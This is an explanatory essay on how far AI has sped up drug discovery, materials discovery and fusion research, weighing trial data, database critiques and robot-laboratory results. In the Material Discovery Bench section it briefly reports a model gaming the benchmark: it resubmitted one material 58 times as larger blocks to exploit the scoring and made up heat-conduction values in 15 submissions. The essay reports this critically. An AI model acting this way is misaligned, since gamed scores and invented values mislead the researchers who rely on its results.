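No AI-discovered drug has full American approval yet, but zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, could get it in early 2027. In two large trials, 69 to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on placebo. The company Nimbus found the drug by using physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and later sold it to the Japanese company Takeda.

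People dispute whether this makes zasocitinib an AI-discovered drug. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Peter Tummino, who runs research at Nimbus, rejects the phrase "first AI-approved drug" because the compound dates from 2020. Human genetics pointed to its target, an enzyme called TYK2, because people who inherit a less active version are less likely to get psoriasis. IntuitionLabs traces the molecule to physics calculations that Nimbus and the software company Schrödinger began around 2016, when there was already good evidence for the target. In 2022, regulators approved another drug that blocks TYK2.

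The most advanced "AI drug" is evidence that computers can help design a very good molecule for a target researchers already trusted. Rentosertib, by contrast, tests the bolder claim that software can also choose the target.

### Eight candidates for every approval

In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues described a long decline in the productivity of drug research. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, and by 2010 it was about 80 times lower. They called this trend Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips.

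The decline happened while drug research technology was improving enormously. DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s, and working out a protein's shape took less than a thousandth of the hours it once had. One of Scannell's explanations is that each new drug has to compete with all the old ones, which are still on sale and often cheap. Another is that companies put too much faith in quickly testing huge numbers of compounds in laboratory systems that poorly predict what happens in people. The second explanation is a reason to doubt that faster design will help a lot.

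In 2020 Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported that the decline had stopped around 2010 and that productivity had recovered slightly since. They thought the main reason was better information about which targets matter in disease. But productivity is still far below its early levels, and there is no sign yet that AI has raised it. In August 2026 Bender and colleagues, including Scannell and Shaywitz, published a critique in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026). Adapting an economist's old remark about computers, they ask why AI is visible everywhere in the drug industry except in its productivity statistics.

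Their answer concerns where drugs fail. According to a Reuters report on the broadcaster KSL's website, regulators approve only about 12% of the candidates that enter trials. Estimates vary, and multiplying the shares in the table of trial phases gives only 6 or 7%. At 12%, each approval takes about eight candidates (1/0.12), and doubling the rate to 24% would reduce that to about four.

To see how much this matters, suppose that 60% of candidates pass phase 1, a third of those pass phase 2 and 60% of those pass phase 3, so 12% pass all three. The table uses invented but plausible costs per candidate to compare halving the cost of design with doubling the success rate in phase 2. Costs in the table are in millions of dollars per approved drug.

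| | Now | Design at half the cost | Phase 2 success doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates entering trials | 8.3 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Design and laboratory tests ($24 million each) | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Phase 1 ($12 million each) | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Phase 2 ($40 million each) | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Phase 3 ($150 million each) | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Total | 750 | 650 | 500 |

With these figures, doubling the phase 2 success rate would save more than making design free, which would still leave a total of $550 million. That comparison depends on the costs I invented. Whatever the costs, though, doubling the phase 2 success rate saves more than halving the cost of design, because it halves every cost up to the end of that phase, including design.

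Using their own model, Bender and his co-authors also find that improving success in trials, especially around phase 2, would help most, while much of the work on AI goes into finding molecules, where data is plentiful. Shaywitz compares this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

There is good evidence that information available before a trial can improve the odds of success. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetics had already linked their target to the disease. Zasocitinib is an example of a drug with this genetic support. Such evidence has to be weighed together with animal experiments and the results of earlier trials, and a system with broader reasoning might do this better than a person who knows only one of these fields.

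### Models of patients

Some researchers think better reasoning about existing facts won't help much because the necessary ones are missing. Daphne Koller, an AI researcher who runs the drug company insitro, argues that biologists don't yet understand human disease well enough for a clever AI to find cures using what they know. She thinks AI is now good at making molecules that fit a target, but that these are often "keys for the wrong locks". About a quarter of the drug-target pairings under development in 2024 involved just 37 targets. Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computer models of molecules, told an audience in Shanghai that there are good models of atoms and proteins, but "we don't have good computer models for patients".

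Neither Koller nor Levitt thinks this is permanent. Koller expects AI to transform medicine eventually, and says companies can build a useful model of one disease without first understanding the whole body. Levitt said he would not be surprised if phase 3 results were predictable in five years.

Peter Coveney, a computational scientist at University College London, told Scientific Computing World that AI usually plays no part in the stages after a drug's discovery. Some companies are trying to change this by simulating trials. They create virtual patients who meet a real trial's entry rules, model what the drug would do in each, and compare the results with a virtual control group. A simulation takes a month or less. Insilico Medicine also has a program for predicting trial results, inClinico, according to its *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026).

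The best public test so far comes from BioinvestGPT, a small company in Copenhagen. In July 2026 it gave Reuters its predictions for several large trials before anyone knew the results, and by October five of the first six had been right. It correctly predicted that Novartis's drug del-desiran, for a rare muscular dystrophy, would show no significant benefit. Novartis had expected the drug to earn $5 billion a year at its peak, and the company's shares fell 11% when the trial failed. BioinvestGPT also correctly predicted that two vaccines, one for melanoma and one for pneumococcal disease, would succeed, and that two heart drugs would have disappointing results.

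Its mistake was to predict success for pelacarsen, another Novartis drug, which lowers the level of a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood but didn't reduce heart attacks and strokes. The company's co-founder, Bragi Lovetrue, said the model had the mechanism wrong because it left out inherited differences in the size of the particle. This is the sort of gap Levitt and Koller have in mind, since a simulation can only include biology that its builders know about.

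The company made its predictions in advance, so it could not adjust them afterwards. But six trials are far too few to show that the method works. A forecaster who is right 70% of the time, perhaps just from reading the results of earlier trials, would have about a 42% chance of getting at least five out of six right. The prediction for one of the heart drugs, "a weak benefit", is also easier to get right than a number.

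BioinvestGPT has since predicted that zasocitinib will fail in the bowel diseases Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis, and that Biogen's drug litifilimab will fail in the most common kind of lupus. The results were due before the end of 2026. Takeda's head of research, Andy Plump, says he has "immense confidence" in how zasocitinib works and doubts that AI can yet make definitive predictions. Diana Gallagher of Biogen points out that regulators have approved only two biologic drugs for lupus, so a program that learns from past trials may be biased towards predicting failure. Someone who predicted failure for every drug entering trials would be right about 88% of the time, but would never identify a drug that works.

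## Predicted crystals and robot laboratories: the search for new materials

A chemist with a furnace can often test a predicted material in a day or two, while a drug needs years of trials. We might therefore expect AI to find useful materials sooner than medicines. Better materials would matter a great deal because the performance of batteries, solar panels and computer chips depends on them.

To find a useful new material, researchers have to predict a combination of atoms that will hold together, make it, confirm that they made what they intended, and show that it does something better than existing materials. Nearly all the huge numbers that companies have announced since 2023 are counts of predicted materials, because computers can do the prediction alone.

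### How to predict that a crystal will hold together

In a crystal, atoms sit in a pattern that repeats in every direction. Researchers call a crystal stable if its atoms could not lower their energy by regrouping into other substances. They calculate the energy with density functional theory, an approximate way of solving the quantum mechanical equations for the electrons that bind the atoms.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that elements A and B form one known compound, AB, and that each atom in it has 400 meV less energy than in the pure elements. (A meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt, a unit of energy that suits single atoms.) Someone then proposes a new compound, A₃B. The same four atoms could instead form two atoms of pure A and one AB pair, with an average energy of

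$$\frac{0 + 0 - 400 - 400}{4} = -200 \text{ meV per atom}.$$

If the calculation gives −230 meV for A₃B, that is 30 meV lower than a mixture of A and AB, so A₃B counts as stable. At −180 meV, it would tend to separate into A and AB. The lowest energies available at each composition form a line called the convex hull, and a predicted crystal has to lie on or below it to count as stable.

Diamond fails this test because carbon atoms have slightly less energy in graphite, yet diamonds last. Other crystals may pass only because nobody has calculated the energy of the substance they would turn into. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, looked up 31 proposed compounds that appear in more than one public database. For 14 of them, one database puts the compound below the line and another above it.

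The calculation also assumes a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero. In a furnace, two similar elements often mix at random over the same positions, like white and brown eggs that someone has put in a box without looking at the colour. There are far more mixed arrangements than ordered ones, and heat favours the mixture for that reason. At 1,000 °C, or 1,273 kelvin, mixing two elements equally is worth

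$$kT \ln 2 \approx 0.0862 \times 1273 \times 0.693 \approx 76 \text{ meV}$$

for each shared position, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. If half the atoms sit in shared positions, that comes to 38 meV per atom. The ordered crystal wins at this temperature only if its energy is lower than the mixture's by more than that, and for similar elements the difference is often smaller.

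### 2.2 million crystals on paper

In November 2023 Google DeepMind published GNoME, a neural network that estimates a crystal's energy much faster than the full calculation. The team trained it on energies from the Materials Project, a public database at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, and used it to pick promising candidates, many of which came from swapping elements in known crystals. They then ran the full calculation on the candidates and added the results to the training data. According to Chemistry World's *Robotic chemistry lab joins forces with Google AI*, about 10% of the selected crystals were stable by this calculation at the start, and about 80% by the end.

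GNoME found 2.2 million crystals below the existing hull. Because the new crystals also compete with one another, only about 381,000 remained on the hull once the team had redrawn it to include them all. The GNoME paper called this "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity", where "known" means that a computer had calculated their energies. *From prediction to realization*, a review of AI in this field, reports that people had made several hundred such predicted structures.

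In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (2024), Cheetham and Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, looked for predictions that were new, credible and useful, and found "scant evidence" of any that were all three. They picked ten of the 384,870 entries in DeepMind's database at random and found a known crystal with essentially the same structure for every one. Usually the only difference was that the prediction put very similar elements in separate positions, while a real crystal would almost certainly mix them.

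The whole database shows signs of the same problem. Artificial ordering makes a crystal less symmetrical, and the four most common types of symmetry in the database, covering about 34% of entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. Among known crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre, and it accounts for about 1%. The database also has about 41,700 entries (11%) that contain radioactive elements such as actinium, which is so rare that a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram.

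Cheetham and Seshadri examined only a few hundred entries closely, so they can't rule out useful crystals among the rest. They also welcomed the method. They think most breakthroughs in materials come from exploring compounds that chemists already know, so a list ten times longer would be valuable if its entries were real. DeepMind stood by the paper and pointed out that other scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials. Materials scientists who spoke to 404 Media in 2024 thought AI was very promising for their field, but did not think Google had suddenly made a great breakthrough.

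### Seventeen days in the A-Lab

A second paper, published on the same day as GNoME's, seemed to show that robots could turn such predictions into real materials. In the A-Lab at Berkeley, robots mix powders, heat them and measure the products. Software trained on published articles suggests the recipes, and when one fails, an algorithm uses the result to choose another. The team reported that the laboratory ran about 21 experiments a day for 17 days and made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets. Yan Zeng, one of the researchers, estimated that this was 50 to 100 times as efficient as working by hand.

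The A-Lab identifies its products by X-ray diffraction. X-rays bounce off the regular layers of atoms in a crystal at particular angles, producing a pattern of lines characteristic of that crystal. Software then adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. X-rays respond to the number of electrons in an atom, so neighbouring elements such as iron, with 26 electrons, and cobalt, with 27, look almost the same. Di Gianluca and colleagues calculate that, in two of their alloys, an orderly arrangement of the two metals would add lines no more than 0.04% as strong as the strongest line.

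In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), chemists at Princeton University and University College London, checked the A-Lab's results by hand. They examined 43 products, including two that needed some human help, and concluded that none was new. They judged that about two thirds were known disordered versions of the ordered crystals in the database. Their main criticism of the method was that the software looked for evidence of the target without testing whether known substances could explain the pattern equally well. Because the main database of known crystals has roughly 200,000 entries, they argued, a known substance is usually the more likely explanation.

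The A-Lab team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) replied in *Author Correction*, a correction to the original paper. They removed one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes. They then re-examined the patterns by hand, confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive, so the count is now 36 of 57 targets. They also said that by "new" they meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". Helix (2026) calls this a semantic retort, but under that definition the paper does not necessarily show that the lab made materials new to science.

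The A-Lab team also counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, and Leeman's group does not. This largely explains why the A-Lab team reports 36 successes and Leeman's group reports no new materials. After the correction, the paper is fairly good evidence that robots and software can choose recipes and make many of the compounds on a list, but it is no longer evidence that they discovered dozens of new materials in 17 days.

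The laboratory has kept running since then, and Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that it now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. People still decide what to investigate. When a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix it from bed.

### Thirty-four predictions in a furnace

Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida tested the databases by trying to make 34 three-element compounds that the Materials Project or one of two similar databases listed as stable or nearly so. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc and then heated some samples at 1,000 °C for a week. They identified the products by X-ray diffraction and, to avoid the A-Lab's problem, compared ordered and disordered models of each one.

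Eight of the 34 compounds formed an ordered structure, though in two of these it differed slightly from the prediction. Ten formed disordered versions, 11 separated into several substances, and the other five gave a different mixture or something the team couldn't identify. Other researchers had already reported three of the eight ordered compounds, which the team found out only through a later, more thorough literature search. One of the three was in the standard database of known crystals, but the Materials Project still labelled it "theoretical", the label the A-Lab had used to choose its targets. Only three of the 34 predictions led to a compound that was new and had the predicted structure.

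Earlier tests gave very different results. In 2015 Romain Gautier and colleagues tried to make 16 predicted compounds from one chemical family and made 15. Narayan and colleagues tried to make 15 sulfides and selenides and made none. Prein and colleagues made seven of 16, but said that six of these were already in the literature.

| Test | Compounds tried | Made | Made and new to science |
|---|---|---|---|
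| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| A-Lab, corrected count | 57 | 36 | None, according to Leeman and colleagues |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | 3 |

Gautier's group did better than a much larger search through all kinds of chemistry, partly because it worked in a family of compounds that chemists understand. All its candidates had 18 outer electrons per unit, a number that tends to make such compounds stable. Its best products also lay at least 130 meV per atom below the hull, while the eight that formed in Florida typically lay about 25 meV below it.

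The Florida team found that three simple checks would have picked out the successes. Eleven of the 34 candidates had a low predicted risk of disorder, lay below the hull in one database and kept their shape when a model simulated small vibrations of the atoms. Eight of those 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. But the team chose these checks after seeing the results, so the success rate on new candidates will probably be lower.

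These tests did not measure whether the materials were useful. In 2025 Microsoft published MatterGen, a program that proposes crystals to match a desired property. Its team requested a material with a specified resistance to compression, made one of the suggestions, TaCr₂O₆, and measured a value within 20% of the target. The prediction was a success, but according to Di Gianluca and colleagues, chemists had already made the disordered form of this compound in 1971.

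### A study that nobody can use

The claim that AI had helped a company's scientists discover 44% more materials came from a paper by an MIT doctoral student. The paper described 1,018 scientists, whose teams received the AI tool at randomly chosen times, and also reported 39% more patents and 17% more product prototypes. According to the paper, the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the weakest third gained little, and 82% of the scientists became less satisfied with their work.

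A random rollout is a strong design because it separates the effect of the tool from differences between the teams. But in May 2025 MIT questioned the "provenance, reliability or validity" of the data and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It gave few details, citing student privacy.

MIT doubts where the data came from, so readers can't correct the result or treat it as an upper limit, as they sometimes can when a study's method is flawed. Halving the 44% to be cautious would only produce another unsupported number. The same problem affects the claim that AI helps the best scientists most, and any forecast that used either result. The withdrawal isn't evidence that AI tools don't help, but it leaves no trustworthy measurement of how much faster a company finds materials when its scientists use AI.

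### Five hundred materials and one recipe

GNoME is a specialised system, and a language model might do better because it can combine calculation with what it has read about making materials. Discovered Materials, a start-up in San Francisco, tests this on a problem from the chip industry. Engineers want to stack memory directly on top of processors, but the stack overheats because its insulating layers conduct heat poorly.

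Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* gives an AI model simulation tools to search for a new electrical insulator. A candidate counts if, in a computer simulation, it conducts heat well enough, insulates well enough, is stiff enough and keeps its structure when its atoms vibrate. Seven models found more than 500 such materials across all runs. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged four per run, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged 3.4.

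The models also had to write a recipe for making each material as a thin film. Another language model graded the recipes using criteria written by experts, who also checked its grading. Of the 80 recipes from GPT-5.6 Sol, 65 had critical flaws, 14 were worth a try but unlikely to work, and one was plausible. No other model produced a plausible recipe, and all 43 recipes from the Chinese model Kimi K3 had critical flaws.

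These are the company's own results, and the page's list of models doesn't include GPT-6 Astra. The thresholds also aren't very demanding. Aluminium nitride, which the electronics industry already uses, conducts heat far better than the test requires and insulates well enough to pass. A new material is therefore worth having only if it is easier to put on a chip or better in some other way, so the recipe is especially important.

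Some of the models also cheated. In one run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times by describing larger and larger blocks of it, because the software compared only the smallest repeating unit. In another, it made up a value for heat conduction in 15 submissions in a row. A program that maximises a score will exploit weaknesses in how people calculate it, so researchers need a check that is hard to fool, which for a material means making it and measuring it.

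In late 2026 the company also offered $1 million in prizes for solutions to five open problems in materials science. Academic advisers chose the problems, and one of them, Felipe Jornada of Stanford University, says the field is full of phenomena that people observe but can't explain. Fernholz reports in *A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems* that the company first let leading models work on the problems for several days each, with internet access, and that the models made little progress.

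Several days is little compared with the roughly 100 years of computing time that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, so more computing or a newer model might do better. But Advaith Sridhar, a founder of Discovered Materials, thinks the problems are also harder to state, because materials science, unlike mathematics, often doesn't allow a definite yes or no. He also expects to find an industrially useful material in less than a year. This is a company's forecast, but anyone will be able to check it by the end of 2027.

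### 384 experiments with the same mistake

Google and the chemistry start-up Molecule.one have tested whether an AI system can find a new way to make things. Their project concerned molecules for drugs, but it addressed the weakness seen in the recipes in Material Discovery Bench. They combined Google's language model Gemini 4 Argon with Maria, Molecule.one's chemistry software, which also runs a robot laboratory.

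The project began on 2 October 2026. The researchers asked for a reaction that used a valuable new reagent in a single container, and left the rest to the system. Within three days, the system proposed cutting a single nitrogen atom out of a molecule so that two common building blocks would join through a carbon-carbon bond. Chemists had long wanted precise edits of this kind, so the topic was sensible but not original.

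IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现* reports that Maria planned 384 experiments in half an hour on 12 October, and chemists adjusted the plan. The robots started two days later, and Maria finished analysing the data within about another week. Almost nothing had worked, and although some promising intermediate products had formed, the nitrogen was still there.

Human chemists traced the failures to two ingredients, used in nearly all the experiments, that reacted badly with each other. Neither the people nor the system had foreseen this. One experiment that did not use the pair had succeeded. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that 37 of 96 attempts worked in a second round, with one of the two ingredients replaced and other conditions changed. In a final round of seven reactions in a single container, six gave the right result. By 1 November the team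 had shown that the reaction worked with many starting materials.

The first round shows a danger of running many experiments at once. Nearly all of the 384 experiments depended on one untested assumption, so the search was narrower than it looked. A trial of five or ten reactions would probably have exposed the problem. The robots did reduce the time lost, since a chemist running two reactions a day would have needed more than six months to carry out the first plan.

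The companies call the work "near-autonomous", but people set the type of problem, corrected the plan, diagnosed the failure and confirmed the results by hand. They also found that the AI had misread some of the articles it cited. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* lists the work as a preprint written with Google DeepMind, so other chemists can examine the details, but journal reviewers have not yet approved it.

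An earlier project with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 improved a known reaction that joins certain building blocks of drugs but often has a poor yield, meaning that it produces only a small share of the possible product. According to R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*, Maria ran 10,080 reactions, and an additive suggested by GPT-5.4 raised the average yield from 16.6% to 25.2%. When chemists repeated 14 of the reactions by hand at a larger scale, the additive raised the yield in 11. The improvement is modest but useful to chemists who need many variants of a molecule.

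Stan Jastrzębski, one of Molecule.one's founders, thinks a system able to run tens of thousands of such rounds by itself could produce science unlike anything people do. The two projects are not evidence of this yet, because in both the system chose a goal chemists already had and reached it by methods they could follow.

### Laboratories built to supply the missing data

Critics of Amodei's forecast say that reasoning can't replace missing data. Closed-loop laboratories are an attempt to supply that data. Software picks an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to pick the next one.

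The loop saves the most work when there are many conditions to adjust. The University of Toronto describes a system called AFION that makes nanoparticles and adjusts seven conditions at once, such as the reaction time, the brightness of a light and the concentrations of chemicals. Ten settings for each would give ten million combinations, which would take about 1,300 years to try at the A-Lab's 21 experiments a day. AFION instead tries a few combinations, estimates from the results where better ones are likely to be, and tries those next.

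Another system, Rainbow, used four robots to make tiny crystals that glow in a chosen colour. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that Rainbow carried out 3,648 syntheses, improved the brightness and purity of the light at six target colours, and then increased production 30-fold. Unlike most company announcements, this result is in the published literature, but it is narrow because people chose the family of crystals and the properties to improve.

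Liam Fedus, who helped to create ChatGPT at OpenAI, now runs Periodic Labs, a company building its own laboratory in California. His co-founder, Ekin Dogus Cubuk, worked on both GNoME and the A-Lab paper. In 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), Fedus says published data on materials are too poor to learn from, because two groups can do the same experiment and get different results, articles leave out crucial details, and hardly anyone publishes failures. Like Kevin Kelly, he thinks reading cannot replace experiments.

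Robots could also make faster thinking more useful by shortening experiments. In the hypothetical 12-year programme, thinking ten times faster saved little because 8 years of experiments remained. If robots made those experiments 50 times faster, a speed-up like the one Zeng claimed, they would take 0.16 years. With 0.4 years of thinking, the whole programme would take 0.56 years, about 21 times faster than the original. Fedus says his scientists quickly had more data than they could understand and needed AI to help interpret it. Better reasoning would therefore help much more in a field with fast experiments than in medicine, where research has to wait for patients' bodies to respond.

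However, the loop depends on accurate measurements. The A-Lab's software chose its next recipe partly from its analysis of what the last one had produced. If it misidentified a known disordered compound as the target, it would stop searching too early. Periodic Labs has trained a model called Neon to interpret X-ray patterns and says Neon does this better than GPT-6 Astra, but the only evidence so far is the company's own test.

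Many materials are also hard for robots to make. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) lists high temperatures, complicated processing and multi-step recipes among the obstacles. Robots can't speed up every test either. A laboratory can measure a battery material's conductivity in minutes, but finding out whether the battery still works after ten years takes much longer, even with tests that speed up ageing.

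Lila Sciences, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build laboratories of this kind. On 1 December 2026 Amazon announced it would spend up to $100 million on research there. Reuters reports the work will start with four problems: cooling data centres with less energy, lower-carbon fuels for aircraft and heavy transport, coatings that seal packaging when heated, and tiny flaws in materials that cause errors in quantum computers. Lila's chief executive, Geoffrey von Maltzahn, says the laboratories remove the bottleneck of "verification in reality".

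Amazon's decision shows that a large customer thinks the approach is worth paying for. It is weak evidence that the approach works, because Lila had done only limited work in these four areas and neither company has published the trial that persuaded Amazon's staff. Amazon's scientists will also supply the ideas, so success would mainly show that the loop can carry out a search that people have defined.

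The agreement may not improve the published record that Fedus complains about. Amazon will own the programme's discoveries, and Lila has said that it won't share what it learns from the programme with other customers. Lila's models may learn from the failed experiments, but other researchers will probably never see the results.

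## Fusion plasmas and superconductors: the search for better energy technology

By the bottleneck formula, energy should be among the last fields to benefit from faster thinking, because people have to build large machines to test ideas. But the possible gains are very large, and physicists have pursued two of them for decades. One is a power station that runs on nuclear fusion, the process that heats the Sun. The other is a material that superconducts, or carries electricity without loss, at room temperature. Fusion already works in laboratories but is hard to make practical. Nobody knows whether a room-temperature superconductor can exist at ordinary pressure.

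### What a fusion plasma needs

The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other and fuse only if they collide very fast, which takes temperatures over 100 million °C. At that temperature the electrons come off the atoms, and the gas becomes a plasma. The plasma also has to be dense enough for frequent collisions and keep its heat long enough, which physicists measure by the energy confinement time.

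*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) tracks progress by multiplying a plasma's density (in nuclei per cubic metre), its temperature (in thousands of electronvolts, or keV) and the time it holds its heat (in seconds). One keV is about 11.6 million degrees. A magnetic fusion machine breaks even, producing as much fusion energy as the heating puts in, when this product reaches about 10²¹. A typical plasma has 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, about 250,000 times thinner than air. At 20 keV, it has to hold its heat for half a second to break even, since 10²⁰ × 20 × 0.5 = 10²¹.

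Higher density can make up for a shorter confinement time, but neither can make up for a low temperature. MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, has exceeded 10²¹ at only 2.6 keV, which is too cold to break even.

The gain is the fusion energy divided by the energy that goes into heating the fuel. Most of the leading machines are tokamaks, ring-shaped vessels in which magnets keep the plasma away from the walls.

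| Machine | Method | Gain | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, United States | Lasers | 4.13 (April 2025) | Running |
| JET, Britain | Tokamak | 0.67 (1997), 0.37 (2023) | Closed in 2023 |
| SPARC, United States | Tokamak | Above 10 (design) | Nearly built |
| ITER, France | Tokamak | 10 (design) | Deuterium and tritium from 2039 |

The figure of 4.13 includes as input only the laser energy that reached the target, about 2.1 megajoules. The lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, about 35 times the energy the fusion released.

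Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company that grew out of MIT, is building a tokamak called SPARC. In January 2026 it planned to install all 18 main magnets by the end of the summer and reach net energy in 2027, according to Génération-NT's *CFS : la fusion nucléaire passe à la vitesse supérieure*. By 28 August it had tested 13 of the magnets and expected to start the machine "in coming months", according to the company's own account, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026). Most of the five reasons it gives for its confidence concern decades of experience with tokamaks and the strength of its magnets, and none concerns AI.

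Those magnets let SPARC be far smaller than ITER. Doubling the magnetic field can give up to 16 times the fusion power from the same volume, and SPARC's field can reach 12.2 tesla, compared with 5.3 in ITER.

### Nineteen coils and one network

A plasma can move or change shape within thousandths of a second, so software has to adjust the magnets constantly. Engineers usually design a separate controller for each quantity, such as the plasma's position or its electric current. In 2022 Jonas Degrave, Federico Felici and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne replaced these controllers with a single neural network on TCV, a tokamak there. The network read 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 magnet coils 10,000 times a second.

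The network had learned by trial and reward in a simulator, where losing a plasma does no damage. The researchers chose the shape and current they wanted, and the simulator scored each attempt. They also penalised the network for entering conditions in which they did not trust the simulator. The trained network then ran on the real machine without further adjustment. In the main test, in a vessel 52 cm wide, it kept the plasma's edge within about 0.8 cm of the target and the current within 0.6%. It also held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for a fifth of a second.

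A second problem is the tearing instability, in which magnetic field lines break and reconnect so that heat leaks out. It can end in a disruption, a sudden loss of the whole plasma that can damage the machine. In 2024 Jaemin Seo, Egemen Kolemen and colleagues reported a controller for DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. Their first network, trained on records of past experiments, could predict tearing up to 300 milliseconds ahead. A second network learned from these predictions how to adjust the heating power and the plasma's shape to keep the pressure high and the risk of tearing low. In one comparison, a plasma under ordinary control developed a tearing instability and then disrupted, while a similar one under the new controller lasted to the planned end. The team had only a few such experiments.

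Others have since extended both approaches. NS Energy's *AI Brings Smarter Control to Fusion* describes a network that the Luxembourg company Next Step Fusion trained in simulation and then used to run some of DIII-D's coils directly from raw sensor readings. Researchers at Princeton have built PACMAN, a software framework that leaves split-second decisions to AI while people set the goals. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026) reports that the researchers have tested it in five experiments on a real machine.

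DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced a partnership in October 2025. Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025) reports that Commonwealth will use TORAX, DeepMind's open-source plasma simulator, to tune its SPARC fusion machine before it is fully running. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the partners want to combine TORAX with reinforcement learning to search for the most efficient way to reach net energy. They also plan to develop AI control of SPARC.

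A tokamak's running time is scarce and expensive, so choosing each experiment well could save months. Commonwealth's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, promises much more in POWER Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems, Siemens, NVIDIA Will Develop Fusion Digital Twin*, saying that years of experiments will be compressed into weeks of simulation. But until SPARC runs, nobody can check a simulation of it against the real machine. The controllers are also specialised and handle only part of the job. Felici, who has since founded a company that makes control systems, says in 24tv.ua's *Бывшие инженеры Google собираются обуздать самую горячую плазму во Вселенной* that he would not advocate letting AI run a whole reactor.

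### A conjecture about lopsided rings

General reasoning has contributed something different, a mathematical result about plasmas in stellarators. A stellarator is a fusion machine whose magnets twist the plasma into a lopsided ring. To hold heat well, the plasma should have surfaces of equal pressure that fit inside one another, like the layers of a leek bent into a circle. In 1967 the mathematician Harold Grad conjectured that smooth solutions with such surfaces exist only for symmetrical shapes, apart from isolated exceptions.

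Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor (2026), in *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture*, show that the conjecture is false. They began work in July 2026 and published in September. They set up the problem and wrote a detailed plan of the proof. Language models from OpenAI and Anthropic then filled in technical details, helped with calculations and wrote a version in Lean under the mathematicians' guidance. In October, Udinmwen (2026), in *AI just found new solutions for magnetic fields in fusion reactors*, credited Google's Gemini 4 Argon with helping to overturn the conjecture in a few hours, but the September paper was already out.

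The first counterexamples to Grad's conjecture would make poor reactors because their magnetic field vanishes at the centre of the plasma, where a stellarator needs a strong field running the long way round the ring. *Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces* (Landreman, 2026) soon gave explicit formulas for counterexamples without this defect. Anyone can check them by substitution, and engineers can use them to test design software. *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture of any knot type* (Enciso, Peñafiel-Tomás and Peralta-Salas, 2026) extended the result to rings tied in any knot.

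Engineers had been designing stellarators for decades with programs that assume nested surfaces, so they did not need a theorem to do so. The work on the theorem does show that language models can speed up theoretical research on fusion when experts supply the plan.

Broader reasoning might help more where specialities meet. In 2011 JET replaced its carbon wall, which trapped tritium, with one of beryllium and tungsten. The new wall trapped much less, but the plasma at first held its heat less well, and the team needed years to restore its performance. A system that knew both plasma physics and materials science might have foreseen some of these difficulties. It might also diagnose a failed experiment by recognising a fault that another laboratory had reported long before, much as Swanson connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome.

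### Neutrons, tritium and concrete

When deuterium and tritium fuse, a neutron carries away 80% of the energy. Neutrons have no electric charge, so magnets can't hold them, and they hit the wall. There they knock atoms out of place and create helium inside the metal, which can make it swell and turn brittle. Most neutrons in ordinary nuclear reactors have much less energy and produce far less helium in steel, so decades of data from those reactors only partly apply.

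Nobody has exposed a reactor wall to years of fusion neutrons at the intensity expected in a power station. Spain is building an accelerator near Granada, IFMIF-DONES, to test small samples, but it won't start before the 2030s. If a wall has to last five years and the test source is three times as intense as a power station, each test takes 20 months. Better reasoning, by people or machines, could reduce the number of alloys that need testing but wouldn't shorten each test.

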